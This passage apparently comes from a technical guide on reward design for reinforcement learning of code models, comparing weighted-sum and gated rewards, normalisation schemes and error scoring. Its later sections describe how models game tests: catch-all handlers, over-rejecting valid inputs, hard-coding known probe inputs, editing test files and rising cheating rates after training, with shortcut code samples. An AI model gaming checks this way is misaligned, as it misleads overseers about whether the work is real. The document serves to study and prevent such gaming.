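Xu and colleagues never use the generated tests to reward the solver. Li et al. (2026) also train a test writer adversarially in *ATGen*, and report that it provides a better reward for training code models. Anyone who adapts the two-stage method for this purpose should add a validator, because the method's reward doesn't check whether an input obeys the task's rules. If the reference were the one-line mean, a test requiring 1 for `[-3, 5]` would count as correct but reject every program that properly raises an error.

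## Combining correctness and robustness into one reward

GRPO needs a single reward for each attempt, so a designer who uses both hidden tests and robustness tests must combine their results into one number.

Let C be 1 if an attempt passes every hidden test and 0 otherwise. Let B be the fraction of robustness tests it passes, and let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight on robustness. There are two simple ways to combine them:

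- **Weighted sum:** (1 − w)C + wB
- **Gate:** C(1 − w + wB)

A gate is a condition that must hold before another part of the reward counts, in this case passing all the hidden tests. A correct attempt earns 1 − w + wB under either formula. An incorrect attempt earns wB under the sum and nothing under the gated formula.

Suppose w is 0.3 and the robustness suite contains four of the earlier pairs, the ones built on `[]`, `[-3, 5]`, `[5, -3]` and `[4, -2, 6]`. The model makes these four attempts:

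| Attempt | C | B | Sum | Gate | Advantage, sum | Advantage, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mean, both input checks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Correct mean, checks only for an empty list | 1 | 0.25 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Midpoint, both input checks | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.56 | −0.98 |
| Memorised answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.32 | −0.98 |

The midpoint program passes all four pairs because it rejects the bad lists and the midpoint happens to equal the mean in every permitted neighbour, but it fails the hidden test on `[0.5, 1.5, 4]`.

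In this group the choice of formula makes little difference. Both formulas reinforce the careful program most and discourage the midpoint, though the sum does so less strongly. The weight in the sum needs to stay below 0.5, because above that a wrong program with perfect input checks would earn more than a correct program with none.

### Why a small weight is no protection

Now suppose that none of the four attempts is correct. One is the midpoint program with both input checks, and the other three fail every test. Under the sum, the rewards are w, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is w/4 and their (population) standard deviation is w√3/4, so the advantage of the midpoint program is:

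A = (w − w/4) / (w√3/4) = √3 ≈ 1.73

The weight w cancels, so the advantage is 1.73 whether w is 0.3 or 0.001. The only correct attempt in the first example had the same advantage, so training would push the model toward the midpoint program as hard as toward a real solution. Dividing by the standard deviation also cancelled the small factor in RobustTests' partial credit.

Under the gate, all four attempts earn 0, so none has an advantage. The model therefore learns nothing about robustness from a task until at least one attempt solves it, even if some attempts handle bad input much better than others. A weak model could take a long time to solve a hard task.

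But rewarding correctness alone (C) gives no signal on those tasks either, so the gate loses nothing by comparison. On tasks that every attempt solves, the gate adds a signal if the attempts differ in robustness.

The weight also cancels on those solved tasks under both formulas. If all four attempts are correct and only one passes the robustness tests, that one has an advantage of 1.73 for any w above zero. This is usually useful, because the model will learn to check inputs even with a small weight once it can solve the task. But a small weight doesn't limit the harm from a faulty robustness test. If four correct attempts differ only on one faulty test out of twenty, the attempt that passes it can still have an advantage of 1.73.

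So with ordinary GRPO, w matters only in groups that contain both correct and incorrect attempts. The next table shows its effect under the gate, using the original four attempts:

| w | Correct, both checks | Correct, checks only for an empty list | Each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 0.92 | −1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.23 | 0.73 | −0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 0.51 | −0.95 |
| 1 | 1.68 | −0.15 | −0.76 |

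A higher weight w widens the reward gap between the careful program and the careless one. At w = 1 the gate becomes C × B, and training discourages the careless program even though it passes every hidden test.

In recipes that leave out the division, the sum still reinforces a wrong program, but the designer controls how strongly by setting w. In the group with no correct attempt, the midpoint program gets an advantage of 0.75w, which is 0.225 for w = 0.3 and 0.0075 for w = 0.01.

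### What happened with security and speed

Security and speed pose the same design problem as robustness, because a program can be secure or fast and still give wrong answers. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) used a weighted sum as the reward, with 0.6 on functional correctness and 0.4 on security. The security score came from Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for risky patterns. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters using PPO, then tested four versions of it on 20 problems each.

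Every program got the full 0.4 for security, so that part of the reward couldn't distinguish the four versions. It made up almost all of the mean reward, which was 0.40 for three versions and 0.41 for the fourth. The evaluation doesn't show whether the security score also stayed constant during training. If it did, the model learned nothing from it, because a constant cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the expected reward from the actual one.

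Programs that couldn't run also got full marks for security. Before reinforcement learning, only 45% of the model's programs were valid Python, yet all of its programs counted as secure. Similarly, on a larger benchmark in the same paper, StarCoder2-7B had the highest share of programs free of findings among three models, at 99.7%, but the lowest share of correct programs, at 1.3%. A gate would have given no security reward to programs that don't work.

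The evidence on speed is better. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with rewards that combined correctness and speed in many ways. They used about 1,000 competition problems and ranked each program's running time against those of human solutions. The table shows the share of programs that were correct after training, and the share that were correct and in the faster half of the human ranking.

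| Reward | Correct | Correct and fast |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, including the larger speed tests | 46.9% | 20.6% |
| One pass-or-fail reward for being correct and fast | 46.2% | 31.3% |
| Gate, with speed as pass or fail | 47.6% | 29.8% |
| Gate, with a continuous speed score, w = 0.5 | 47.6% | 24.3% |
| The same, w = 0.33 | 47.1% | 21.9% |
| The same, w = 0.25 | 46.4% | 21.4% |
| Weighted sum, with speed as pass or fail | 35.8% | 25.4% |
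| Separate correctness and speed tasks | 30.3% | 21.8% |
| Speed only | 0% | 0% |

The weighted sum lowered correctness by about 11 points and produced fewer fast, correct programs than the best gated version. The researchers attribute the drop to fast but wrong programs that still earned part of the reward. They repeated the comparison with a second way of rewarding speed. Across both speed rewards, correctness was 36% to 42% with the weighted sums and 46% to 48% with the gated and single pass-or-fail rewards.

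The weights in the table restate the paper's reward scale in terms of the gate formula. Incorrect programs earned −1, and correct ones earned between 0 and 1, between 0.33 and 1, or between 0.5 and 1, depending on their speed. The training did not divide by the standard deviation, so the weight had its full effect. At w = 0.25, the model's programs were barely faster than with correctness alone. Raising w to 0.5 improved speed without reducing correctness, which suggests that designers who use a gate can set a fairly high weight.

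Pass-or-fail speed scores worked better than continuous ones, probably because running times are noisy and a threshold removes some of the noise. Robustness tests mostly give the same result every time, so pass-or-fail scoring may not have the same advantage for them.

The paper also suggests that a strict condition can hinder training. When only programs that were both correct and fast earned the full reward, 40% to 50% of groups could give no training signal at the start. With one set of very strict time limits, so many groups gave no signal that the researchers stopped those runs halfway. At that point, correctness was 31% to 36%, compared with 41% to 43% for two other designs. A reward that requires an attempt to pass every hidden test and every robustness test could have the same problem. The gate is less strict, because a correct program with no input checks still earns 1 − w.

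A weighted sum doesn't always harm correctness. In *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) added up scores for syntax, style and security warnings, unit tests, and similarity to a reference program's data flow. After training, their 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 65.3% of a set of beginner-level Python problems, up from 46.0%. They used PPO, which doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation, and they applied some penalties to the tokens that caused them. They say that the contributions of the parts still need separate tests. They also didn't try a gate, so the result doesn't show that a sum works better than one.

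Masud and colleagues recommend filtering by correctness when combining rewards for code generation. Posterior-GRPO, a system in their survey, scores the quality of a model's reasoning but adds that score to the reward only if the resulting program runs successfully.

### Normalising each part separately

If dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, one remedy is to divide before applying the weight. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose this for any task with several rewards. (The name stands for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization.) Their method has three steps:

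1. Within each group, calculate a separate advantage for each part of the reward, such as one for C and one for B.
2. Multiply each advantage by its weight and add them up.
3. Rescale the totals across all the tasks in the batch.

Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards before normalizing them, which loses information. Suppose a group has two attempts and two pass-or-fail rewards, and the worse attempt earns neither. GRPO gives the better attempt the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO gives it twice as much advantage for earning both as for earning one.

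In the group with no correct attempt, every C is the same, so correctness contributes nothing. The midpoint program's advantage for robustness is 1.73, and its total before the last step is 1.73w, or 0.52 for w = 0.3 and 0.017 for w = 0.01. The weight therefore affects the total again, but the wrong program's total is still positive. If no task in the batch has a correct attempt, the rescaling in the third step cancels the weight again.

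The researchers tested GDPO by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 24,000 coding problems. One setup rewarded the fraction of tests passed and, for correct programs only, a short response. The other also rewarded programs that compiled and ran without crashing. Each cell below gives the percentage of tests passed, followed by the percentage of programs that crashed or didn't compile.

| Problems | GRPO, two rewards | GDPO, two rewards | GRPO, three rewards | GDPO, three rewards |
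|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 67.2 / 25.0 | 68.3 / 23.5 | 68.1 / 20.3 | 67.8 / 18.8 |
| CodeContests | 63.2 / 14.1 | 65.8 / 13.2 | 65.6 / 3.9 | 65.6 / 2.5 |
| Codeforces | 68.1 / 7.0 | 71.2 / 5.6 | 69.5 / 2.5 | 69.4 / 1.8 |
| TACO | 45.1 / 37.7 | 48.4 / 36.2 | 44.4 / 30.0 | 45.1 / 28.0 |

With two rewards, training with GDPO gave a test pass rate 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than training with GRPO. With three, the pass rates were about the same, and GDPO led to slightly fewer crashes. These gains are modest, and the paper gives only one figure for each coding setup. Its results on calling external tools are more reliable because they average five runs. In those tests, GDPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%.

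GDPO doesn't replace the gate. In an experiment on mathematics, one reward was for the right answer and the other for keeping the response under 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn, and the model earned nearly all of it within about 100 steps while its accuracy fell. With either GRPO or GDPO, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses ran over the limit, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect.

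The researchers then gave the length reward only for correct answers. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, although more responses exceeded the length limit. It also made the effect of the weight more predictable. Robustness is likely to resemble length here, because adding a check such as `if not prices` is easier than solving a hard problem.

### A case against separate normalisation

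Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reaches the opposite conclusion about normalising each part separately. The book logs low-budget training runs, many of which failed. Its main example is a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia.

Verma began with a weighted sum that rewarded correct answers and answers supported by the search results, and penalised excessive searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. By step 1,000 the training reward had reached about 0.50 as the model improved on the easier parts of the reward, but accuracy on separate questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%.

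The replacement was a gate. If F is the overlap between the model's answer and the right one, from 0 to 1, and σ is the logistic function, the reward was:

R = F + F × σ(F) × (all the other parts)

The gate gives the other parts of the reward no weight when F is 0 and more weight as the answer improves. A later run that removed the gate but kept other stabilising changes didn't collapse, though its results were worse. So the gate seems to have helped, but it wasn't the only thing keeping training stable.

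A smooth gate can help because it gives partly right answers different rewards, which GRPO can then compare within a group. Verma is mistaken to favor it partly for keeping the reward differentiable, since GRPO never differentiates the reward. For code, the obvious smooth gate would replace C with the fraction of hidden tests passed, but this would bring back the problems of fractional rewards.

Verma next tried giving each of the five parts of the reward its own normalised advantage, in four versions called G1 to G4. None did better than the gate. G1 failed, G2 crashed or became unstable, G3 ran out of memory at about step 213, and G4 had learned nothing by about step 250. Verma suggests that normalising the parts separately produced conflicting updates because they tended to rise and fall together, and that correctness no longer dominated once every part was on the same scale.

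The log is weak evidence against Liu and colleagues' method. Verma also uses the name GDPO but calls the method a separate variant, and the account of it doesn't include rescaling across the batch. Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed to converge without this rescaling. The task in the log was also search rather than programming, and two of the four versions broke down for reasons that may have had little to do with the idea.

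The second explanation does identify a real weakness, however. Suppose two attempts are correct and two are wrong, and all four pass every one of 20 robustness tests except for one correct attempt, which fails a single test. With w = 0.3, the two correct attempts have these advantages (before any rescaling across the batch):

| Method | Correct, 19 of 20 | Correct, 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the gate | 0.98 | 1.02 |
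| Separate normalisation of C and B | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| Separate normalisation of C and C × B | 0.98 | 1.02 |

Normalising B separately turns one failed test into a large penalty, because dividing by a very small standard deviation magnifies a very small difference. If that test were faulty, a correct program would lose most of its advantage. Multiplying B by C first, as in the last row, removes the problem in this group, because the wrong attempts then score 0 for robustness, which makes the standard deviation larger.

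Both sources report better results with a gate that gives credit for the easier parts of the reward only when the answer is right. They disagree about normalising each reward separately, as in GDPO. For a robustness reward, the gate is therefore the more important choice, and GDPO is an optional addition.

Leaving out the division does not always work. When Liu and colleagues tried it on the tool-calling task, 0% of the model's responses followed the required output format, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO. The format reward was probably too small to have an effect, since it ranged only from 0 to 1 while the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. Chambon and colleagues left out the division successfully, but they used a single combined reward whose range they had chosen carefully. Without the division, giving robustness a small weight can protect correctness, but it can also keep the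 model from learning robustness.

### Where a clear error belongs on the scale

So far each robustness test has been pass or fail. That is too coarse for some inputs, because an error message and a plausible wrong number are not equally bad for the caller. For example, three versions of `mean_price` can pass all the ordinary hidden tests and still treat the permitted list `[1e308, 1e308]` differently:

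| Calculation | Result | Possible score |
|---|---|---|
| `sum(p / len(prices) for p in prices)` | 1e308 | 1 |
| `math.fsum(prices) / len(prices)` | Stops with an `OverflowError` | 0.5 |
| `sum(prices) / len(prices)` | Returns infinity | 0 |

Python's `fsum` adds numbers more accurately than `sum` and raises an error if the running total becomes too large, so the caller gets no mean but learns that something went wrong. A pass-or-fail test would give the second and third versions the same score, so training wouldn't favor the one that reports the problem.

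The middle score determines when the model should raise an error instead of returning a result. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a clear error scores e and a silent wrong answer scores 0. If a calculation has a probability p of being right, returning its result scores p on average, so raising an error scores higher whenever p is less than e. If e is 0.5, the model should return a result only if it is more likely right than wrong. In an accounting system, where a wrong total could go unnoticed for months, a designer might prefer 0.8.

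This middle score belongs in B, not C. If the hidden tests also gave e for an error, a program that only raised `ValueError` would get a positive reward on every task. In a group without a better attempt, it could have an advantage of 1.73, however small e was. When only B includes the middle score, the gate keeps this program's reward at zero.

The scale is different for rule-breaking inputs, where raising the required error is correct and earns 1. The middle score can then go to an error of the wrong type. On `[]`, for example, the required `ValueError` could earn 1, a `ZeroDivisionError` 0.2, and returning 0 no reward. This would reward an accidental crash more than a hidden failure. It would also give some reward to code with no input check, so the middle score should be low.

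Fallback values need the most careful scoring. A function that returns yesterday's prices when a server doesn't answer should get full marks if the instruction asks for that. Otherwise it should get none, because the caller can't tell old prices from new ones. If the instruction asks for one retry, a function that retries and returns the mean should earn 1, one that raises a `TimeoutError` after the first failure could earn 0.5, and one that returns 0 should earn nothing.

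Some existing rewards put these outcomes in the reverse order. The functional score in SecureCodeRL is 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if the program also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it prints anything. A program that prints a wrong answer scores three times as high as one that stops with an error. This makes sense for competition problems, where every input is permitted and stopping is never right, but on bad input it would teach the model to hide failures.

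The third reward in the GDPO coding experiment, for not crashing, has a similar flaw, which may have affected the results. With GDPO, adding this reward cut the share of CodeContests programs that crashed or didn't compile from 13.2% to 2.5%, but the share of tests passed barely changed, from 65.8% to 65.6%. Most of the programs that would otherwise have crashed apparently ran to the end and gave wrong answers.

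### Choosing the form and the weight

A designer can settle most of these choices before training starts:

1. **Measure C and B on the untrained model.** Have it write about 16 programs for each task and run both sets of tests. If the correct programs for a task all pass the robustness tests, those tests won't teach anything there. If they all fail, the prompt may be missing a rule.
2. **Use the gate.** If many tasks have no correct attempt, add easier tasks, sample more attempts per task, or train on correctness alone for a while. Changing to a sum would produce a signal on those tasks, but it would reinforce wrong programs. Penalties for harmful acts, such as deleting a user's files, are an exception. Verma keeps safety penalties outside the gate, because a wrong program shouldn't do these things either.
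3. **Find out whether the training code divides by the standard deviation.** If it does, lowering w won't reduce the influence of robustness on tasks that every attempt solves, so faulty tests need fixing or removing. If it doesn't, check that w is large enough to have an effect.
4. **Start with w between 0.3 and 0.5.** The speed experiment supports the upper end of this range, where a gated reward improved speed at no cost to correctness. Robustness may behave differently, so it is worth comparing two or three values in short runs. Keep B as a fraction unless the tests are very reliable. With ten tests and w = 0.5, one faulty test costs a correct program 0.05, but if B were pass or fail it would cost 0.5.
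5. **Score some known programs.** For `mean_price`, these could be the completed function, the one-line mean, the midpoint with both checks, and a function that always raises an error. The rewards should put them in the order that a careful reviewer would.

Chambon and colleagues used a larger version of the last step to choose among their speed rewards. They replaced the model's attempts with human solutions of known quality and checked whether better solutions earned higher rewards. The more consistently a reward rose with quality, the better the results after training tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Each full training run of their smaller model used 64 GPUs for about a day, so ruling out a bad reward before training saved a lot of computing time.

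## How models can game robustness tests

A gate gives no reward to a function that rejects every list, but it still rewards one that computes ordinary means correctly and handles bad input in whatever way the robustness tests accept. The three shortcut versions of `mean_price` below all pass the two public and three hidden tests, but none does everything the instruction asks.

The first catches every error and returns 0:

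```python
def mean_price(prices):
    try:
        return sum(prices) / len(prices)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

The second rejects far more than it should:

```python
def mean_price(prices):
    if not prices or not all(0 < p < 1000 for p in prices):
        raise ValueError("bad prices")
    return sum(prices) / len(prices)
```

The third recognises a few inputs that testers often use:

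```python
def mean_price(prices):
    if prices in ([], [-1], [-3, 5]):
        raise ValueError("bad prices")
    return sum(prices) / len(prices)
```

The table compares them with the completed function on four possible tests.

| Version | Returns a value for `[]` | Raises `ValueError` on `[-3, 5]` | Returns 750 for `[0, 1500]` | Raises `ValueError` on a random list with a negative price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
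| Catches everything | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Rejects too much | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Recognises probes | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Completed function | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The first test is a crude check that the code doesn't crash, and the completed function fails because it follows the instruction. If this test were the whole robustness suite and these were the four attempts in a group, the catch-all would have an advantage of 1.73 and the completed function would have an advantage of −0.58.

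With the other three tests, the completed function has an advantage of 1.41 and the catch-all has −1.41. The other two versions have 0, so training doesn't discourage them. If the completed function is missing from the group, they each have 0.71 and training reinforces them. Counting the three tests as a single pass or fail prevents this, much as the paired tests do with two inputs.

### Catching every error

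A test that requires a `ValueError` exposes the catch-all immediately, but reading the code may not. This version contains the right check and still returns 0 for `[]`, because it catches its own error:

```python
def mean_price(prices):
    try:
        if not prices or min(prices) < 0:
            raise ValueError("need at least one price, and none below zero")
        return sum(prices) / len(prices)
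    except Exception:
        return 0
```

A reward that counted conditions or looked for the word `raise` would give it full marks.

The version that downloads its prices needs a stub that injects a failure, and the test must require the error to reach the caller. If the stub only times out, a model can learn to let `TimeoutError` through and return 0 for every other error. The stub should therefore also drop the connection or send half a response on some runs. It shouldn't contain the test's assertions, because a failed `assert` in Python raises an ordinary exception, which the function's catch-all would swallow. It is safer for the stub to record each call and for the test to check the record after the function has finished.

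Programmers have complained about this kind of code for some time. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) wrote on X in October that language models are "mortally terrified of exceptions" and asked for better rewards in cases where exceptions occur. A second post made fun of how an agent divides one number by another. One reply suggested that a realistic version would also replace missing numbers with defaults and return a result even for invalid input.

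Some models write too little error handling rather than too much. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) collected 450 scripts from three small models and found basic error handling in 3.3% of GPT-4o Mini's scripts, 21.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 23.3% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's.

In a larger-scale study, Parris's AIRA scanner flagged almost twice as many serious problems per file in AI code as in human code. Parris chose the scanner's fifteen checks, such as one for handlers that swallow errors, to match the hypothesis that training teaches models to hide failures. The result is good evidence that these patterns were more common in the AI files. It doesn't show that the AI files were worse overall, because a scanner built around typical human mistakes might have flagged more problems in the human files.

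The comparison also shows only a correlation. The two sets of files came from different projects, which may have needed different amounts of error handling. In a smaller pilot, Parris took the human files from repositories with no commits since 2021, so changes in programming style could also have contributed to the difference in that pilot.

### Does punishing crashes cause it?

Karpathy suspected that reinforcement learning encourages models to overuse exception handling, though he didn't claim to know what the labs were doing. Other programmers argue that training penalises crashes and failed tests, and that a handler that returns a default value makes both less likely. Parris makes a similar argument about human raters.

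A model's incentive to return 0 after an error depends on the reward. Under an all-or-nothing reward for correct answers, a crash and a wrong answer both earn no reward, so returning 0 helps only if 0 is correct. With a fractional reward, returning 0 can increase the reward more often, because 0 is the right answer to many edge cases, such as counting the items in an empty list. The incentive is strongest when code earns credit just for running.

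The reward that Sijwali and Saha used has this flaw, so adding a catch-all handler that prints 0 to a crashing program would raise its score. They sensibly gave partial credit because an all-or-nothing reward gives no more credit to a program that computes a value but doesn't print it than to one with a syntax error. But they didn't measure whether their reward produced more catch-all handlers.

Reinforcement learning on tests is probably not the only cause of try-catch abuse. *From Misuse to Mastery* (2023), which came out before RLVR became popular, reviewed model-written Java for 92 tasks and listed "abuse of try-catch" as one of three main problems with exception handling. Models could have picked up the habit from human code or human ratings, and later training could still have made it worse.

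A study from July 2026 looks at first as if it might settle the matter, because it measures how training affects a model's choice between defensive and fail-fast code. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, wanted to know how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from successive stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The method has three steps:

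1. Write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader and some other authority want opposite things. In one set, the grader prefers `try`/`except` blocks that return a fallback, while users prefer code that stops with an error. A second set reverses the preferences.
2. Train one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe only what the authorities want, never what AI models do, so the model can't simply imitate them.
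3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they write defensive code.

If R₁ is the rate of defensive code when the grader supposedly prefers it, and R₂ is the rate when the grader supposedly prefers the opposite, the gap is:

Δ = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

Rates of 80% and 30% would give a gap of 2.23. A positive gap means the model favors the grader. The logarithms keep the measure sensitive to differences when a model does something nearly always or nearly never.

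The researchers did the same for two other style choices, loops and quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. The gap in the grader's favour grew between the first and last checkpoints, whether the other authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on a set of more realistic programming exercises, and it was measured in only one training run.

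The experiment changed what the models believed about the grader but did not vary the penalty for crashing, so it doesn't test whether punishing crashes produces defensive code. More relevant is a background check which found that, before training on the documents, all four checkpoints had similarly extreme rates of `try`/`except` on the short Python tasks. So there is no clear sign that training between these checkpoints made such code more common, although the pattern could have formed before the first one.

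To test the cause directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, scoring a crash below a wrong answer for one copy and equal to a wrong answer for the other. They could then count the fallbacks each copy writes when a dependency fails.

The study suggests that a robustness reward could also go wrong if a model comes to believe that graders like visible precautions, because it might then add them even where users prefer simple code. Højmark and colleagues describe a run in which a model found a grading script that checked for a particular string-parsing pattern, then put that pattern into an unrelated program. Rewarding the presence of `try` blocks would encourage the same response, which is a good reason to score only what the function does.

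### Rejecting too much

A model can earn reward by rejecting valid inputs if the suite has no permitted neighbours, and a neighbour exposes this only if it is one of the inputs the code wrongly rejects. The six pairs written earlier for `mean_price` include `[0]` and `[0, 2]`, which would catch the second version's mistake about zero. If that version used `0 <= p < 1000` instead, it would pass all six pairs and still reject a laptop priced at 1,200.

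Neighbours are close to the designer's rules, so they often miss a rule that the model invented. The suite therefore also needs permitted inputs far from any boundary, such as very large prices, very long lists and prices with many decimal places. Random permitted lists help if the generator's range is wide. The earlier generator stopped at 1,000, so it would have missed the invented limit.

There is less evidence of over-rejection than of catch-all handlers. Over-rejection may explain part of the drop in ordinary scores in ContractEval, but the results don't establish this. To guard against it, *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a defensive programming prompt that tells the agent to rerun the original tests after adding checks, because "a defensive check that rejects a valid case is a new bug".

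A check can also be merely redundant. For example, `mean_price` might check for an empty list when its only caller has already rejected empty lists. No test of the program's behaviour can detect the second check, and the reward is the same with or without it.

*ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, offers a useful test for such cases, which is whether a precaution would become reasonable if some decisive fact about the project were removed. Here the fact is the caller's own check. Without it, the second check would make sense, so the agent has guarded against a risk the project had already handled. The benchmark treats one or two extra lines as minor and a multi-line guard or a fallback as clear over-defensiveness. A reviewer could apply the same test to a sample of programs during training to find clutter that the robustness score can't detect.

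### Recognising the probes

The third version works because testers are predictable. Someone asked to test a list function on bad input will probably try an empty list, a missing value and −1. The prompt in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* even tells the agent that the hidden tests will go well beyond the example in the task, and lists inputs to try, including empty and missing values, zero, negative numbers and values just past a limit. This is good advice for writing careful code, but it also lets a model guess many of the test inputs without seeing them.

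Designers can counter this by testing on fresh random inputs. The property-based test from earlier puts a negative price somewhere in a random list, so a program that rejects only `[-1]` and `[-3, 5]` will fail almost every time. A program that rejects any list containing exactly −1 will do little better. Designers can still use an example in the prompt to explain a rule, but they should score the program on other lists.

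Models sometimes write special cases for tests they can see. Højmark and colleagues used a task with three ordinary tests and one impossible test, which repeated an input from the first test but required a different answer. No program could pass all four without cheating. Another group had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b in a way that led it to cheat. This version passed the impossible test in 39% of runs, compared with 16% for the original model. It rarely edited the test file, so it mostly passed by adding a line that returned the required value for that input.

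That result concerns visible tests with fixed answers. Nobody seems to have measured how often models guess hidden robustness probes and write special cases for them. A program as blatant as the third version of `mean_price` may be rare. A partial check such as `prices[0] < 0` is probably more common, and the same random inputs catch it.

Models can also tamper with the testing setup. Before *LEGO-RL* (2026) added defences, its agents edited test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4%.

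### Telling a bug from a trick

A designer who sees a program pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones may suspect gaming. Suppose the prompt shows that `[-3, 5]` must raise a `ValueError`, and a hidden test requires the same for `[5, -3]`. These two checks both pass the first test and fail the second:

```python
if prices == [-3, 5]: raise ValueError("bad prices")
if prices[0] < 0: raise ValueError("bad prices")
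```

The first copies the visible test, but the second could easily be an ordinary bug by a programmer who forgot the rest of the list. Khalifa and colleagues point out in *Countdown-Code* that incomplete generalisation and plain mistakes produce the same pattern of results as cheating.

The language model GPT-5 nano therefore read each program alongside its visible and hidden tests. It flagged programs that copied specific values from the visible tests, or returned fixed values that could pass those tests but would not generalise. Its agreement with human reviewers ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is high enough to track trends across many programs, but not to judge a single program reliably.

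The researchers divided the number of flagged programs by the number that passed the visible tests. Dividing by all programs would have made an incompetent model look honest, since a model whose programs all failed would have a rate of zero.

By this measure, cheating learned in an arithmetic environment spread to HumanEval. The models were first trained on about 15,600 example solutions from a stronger model, only 1.2% of which involved cheating, and then with reinforcement learning. From before both stages to after them, the cheating rate rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qwen3-8B's rate was still 3% after the first stage and rose to 17% after reinforcement learning.

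Checking whether a program contains values from the robustness tests also takes some judgement. The correct check `min(prices) < 0` contains a 0, as do many tests, but that 0 comes from the boundary in the instruction. A whole test input copied into the program, such as `[-3, 5]`, is much stronger evidence of gaming.

Both faulty checks fail the hidden test and lose the same credit, so the reward doesn't have to distinguish an honest bug from a copied value. The designer still needs to tell them apart because the remedies differ. If most failures are honest bugs, the model needs more practice with varied inputs, but if most are copied values, the visible tests reveal too much.

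### Testing a relation as well as an answer

Fresh inputs are effective against memorisation because the right behaviour carries over to them and a copied answer doesn't. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a training experiment on logic puzzles. Models received descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and had to give a rule that explained the difference. A good answer might be "a train goes east if it has a red car". A shortcut is to list the eastbound trains by name, which gives every train the right label without explaining the difference.

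A checker that looks only at the labels accepts both a rule about red cars and a list of names. The researchers built a second checker that first renames the trains and cars, so that `train0` might become `t1`, and changes nothing else. Only the rule about red cars still works after the renaming.

They then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, one with each checker as the reward, for about 500 steps. With the fixed names, scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until around step 250. The score on the original puzzles then kept climbing while the score on the renamed ones levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With renaming in the reward, the gap stayed close to zero throughout.

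Because only the checker differed, this is better evidence about causes than any comparison between finished models. Helff and colleagues also found shortcuts in several finished models trained with RLVR and none in the models they believed were trained without it. However, two versions of Olmo 3, one larger and one smaller, were trained with RLVR and took no shortcuts, so RLVR doesn't always lead to them. More computation when answering can make shortcuts more frequent. Out of 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some answers hid the list of names inside what looked like a rule, so a quick reader could miss it.

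The training experiment used one small model and one kind of puzzle, and the answers were logical rules, not Python functions. It is still encouraging for robustness tests, because `mean_price` has similar relations. Multiplying every price by the same positive number should multiply the mean by that number, and it can't turn a forbidden list into a permitted one. With a factor of 500, the three cheap versions behave as follows:

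| Version | `[2, 4]`, then `[1000, 2000]` | `[-3, 5]`, then `[-1500, 2500]` | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches everything | 3, then 1500 | 1, then 500 | Yes |
| Rejects too much | 3, then `ValueError` | `ValueError` both times | No |
| Recognises probes | 3, then 1500 | `ValueError`, then 500 | No |
| Completed function | 3, then 1500 | `ValueError` both times | Yes |

The relation exposes the invented price limit and the memorised probe, but the catch-all passes because it is consistently wrong. Helff and colleagues avoided this problem by checking the renamed puzzles against the correct labels. For `mean_price`, the equivalent check would require a `ValueError` on both `[-3, 5]` and `[-1500, 2500]`, and would draw a new factor each time the task comes up.

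## Checking the tests before and during training

Even a suite with random inputs and paired tests can contain mistakes of its own. Designers can find many of them by running the suite on programs whose quality they already know. These checks go from cheap to expensive:

1. Run the reference solution and an unfinished program several times, each in a fresh environment. The reference must always pass and the unfinished program must always fail.
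2. Run several correct programs that differ in design.
3. Run deliberately broken programs, each with a known fault.
4. Run trivial programs, such as one that always returns 0 and one that always raises an error. They should score about zero.
5. Count false positives and false negatives separately for the hidden tests and the robustness tests.
6. Feed the grader, the program that runs the tests and sets the reward, many kinds of wrong answer.
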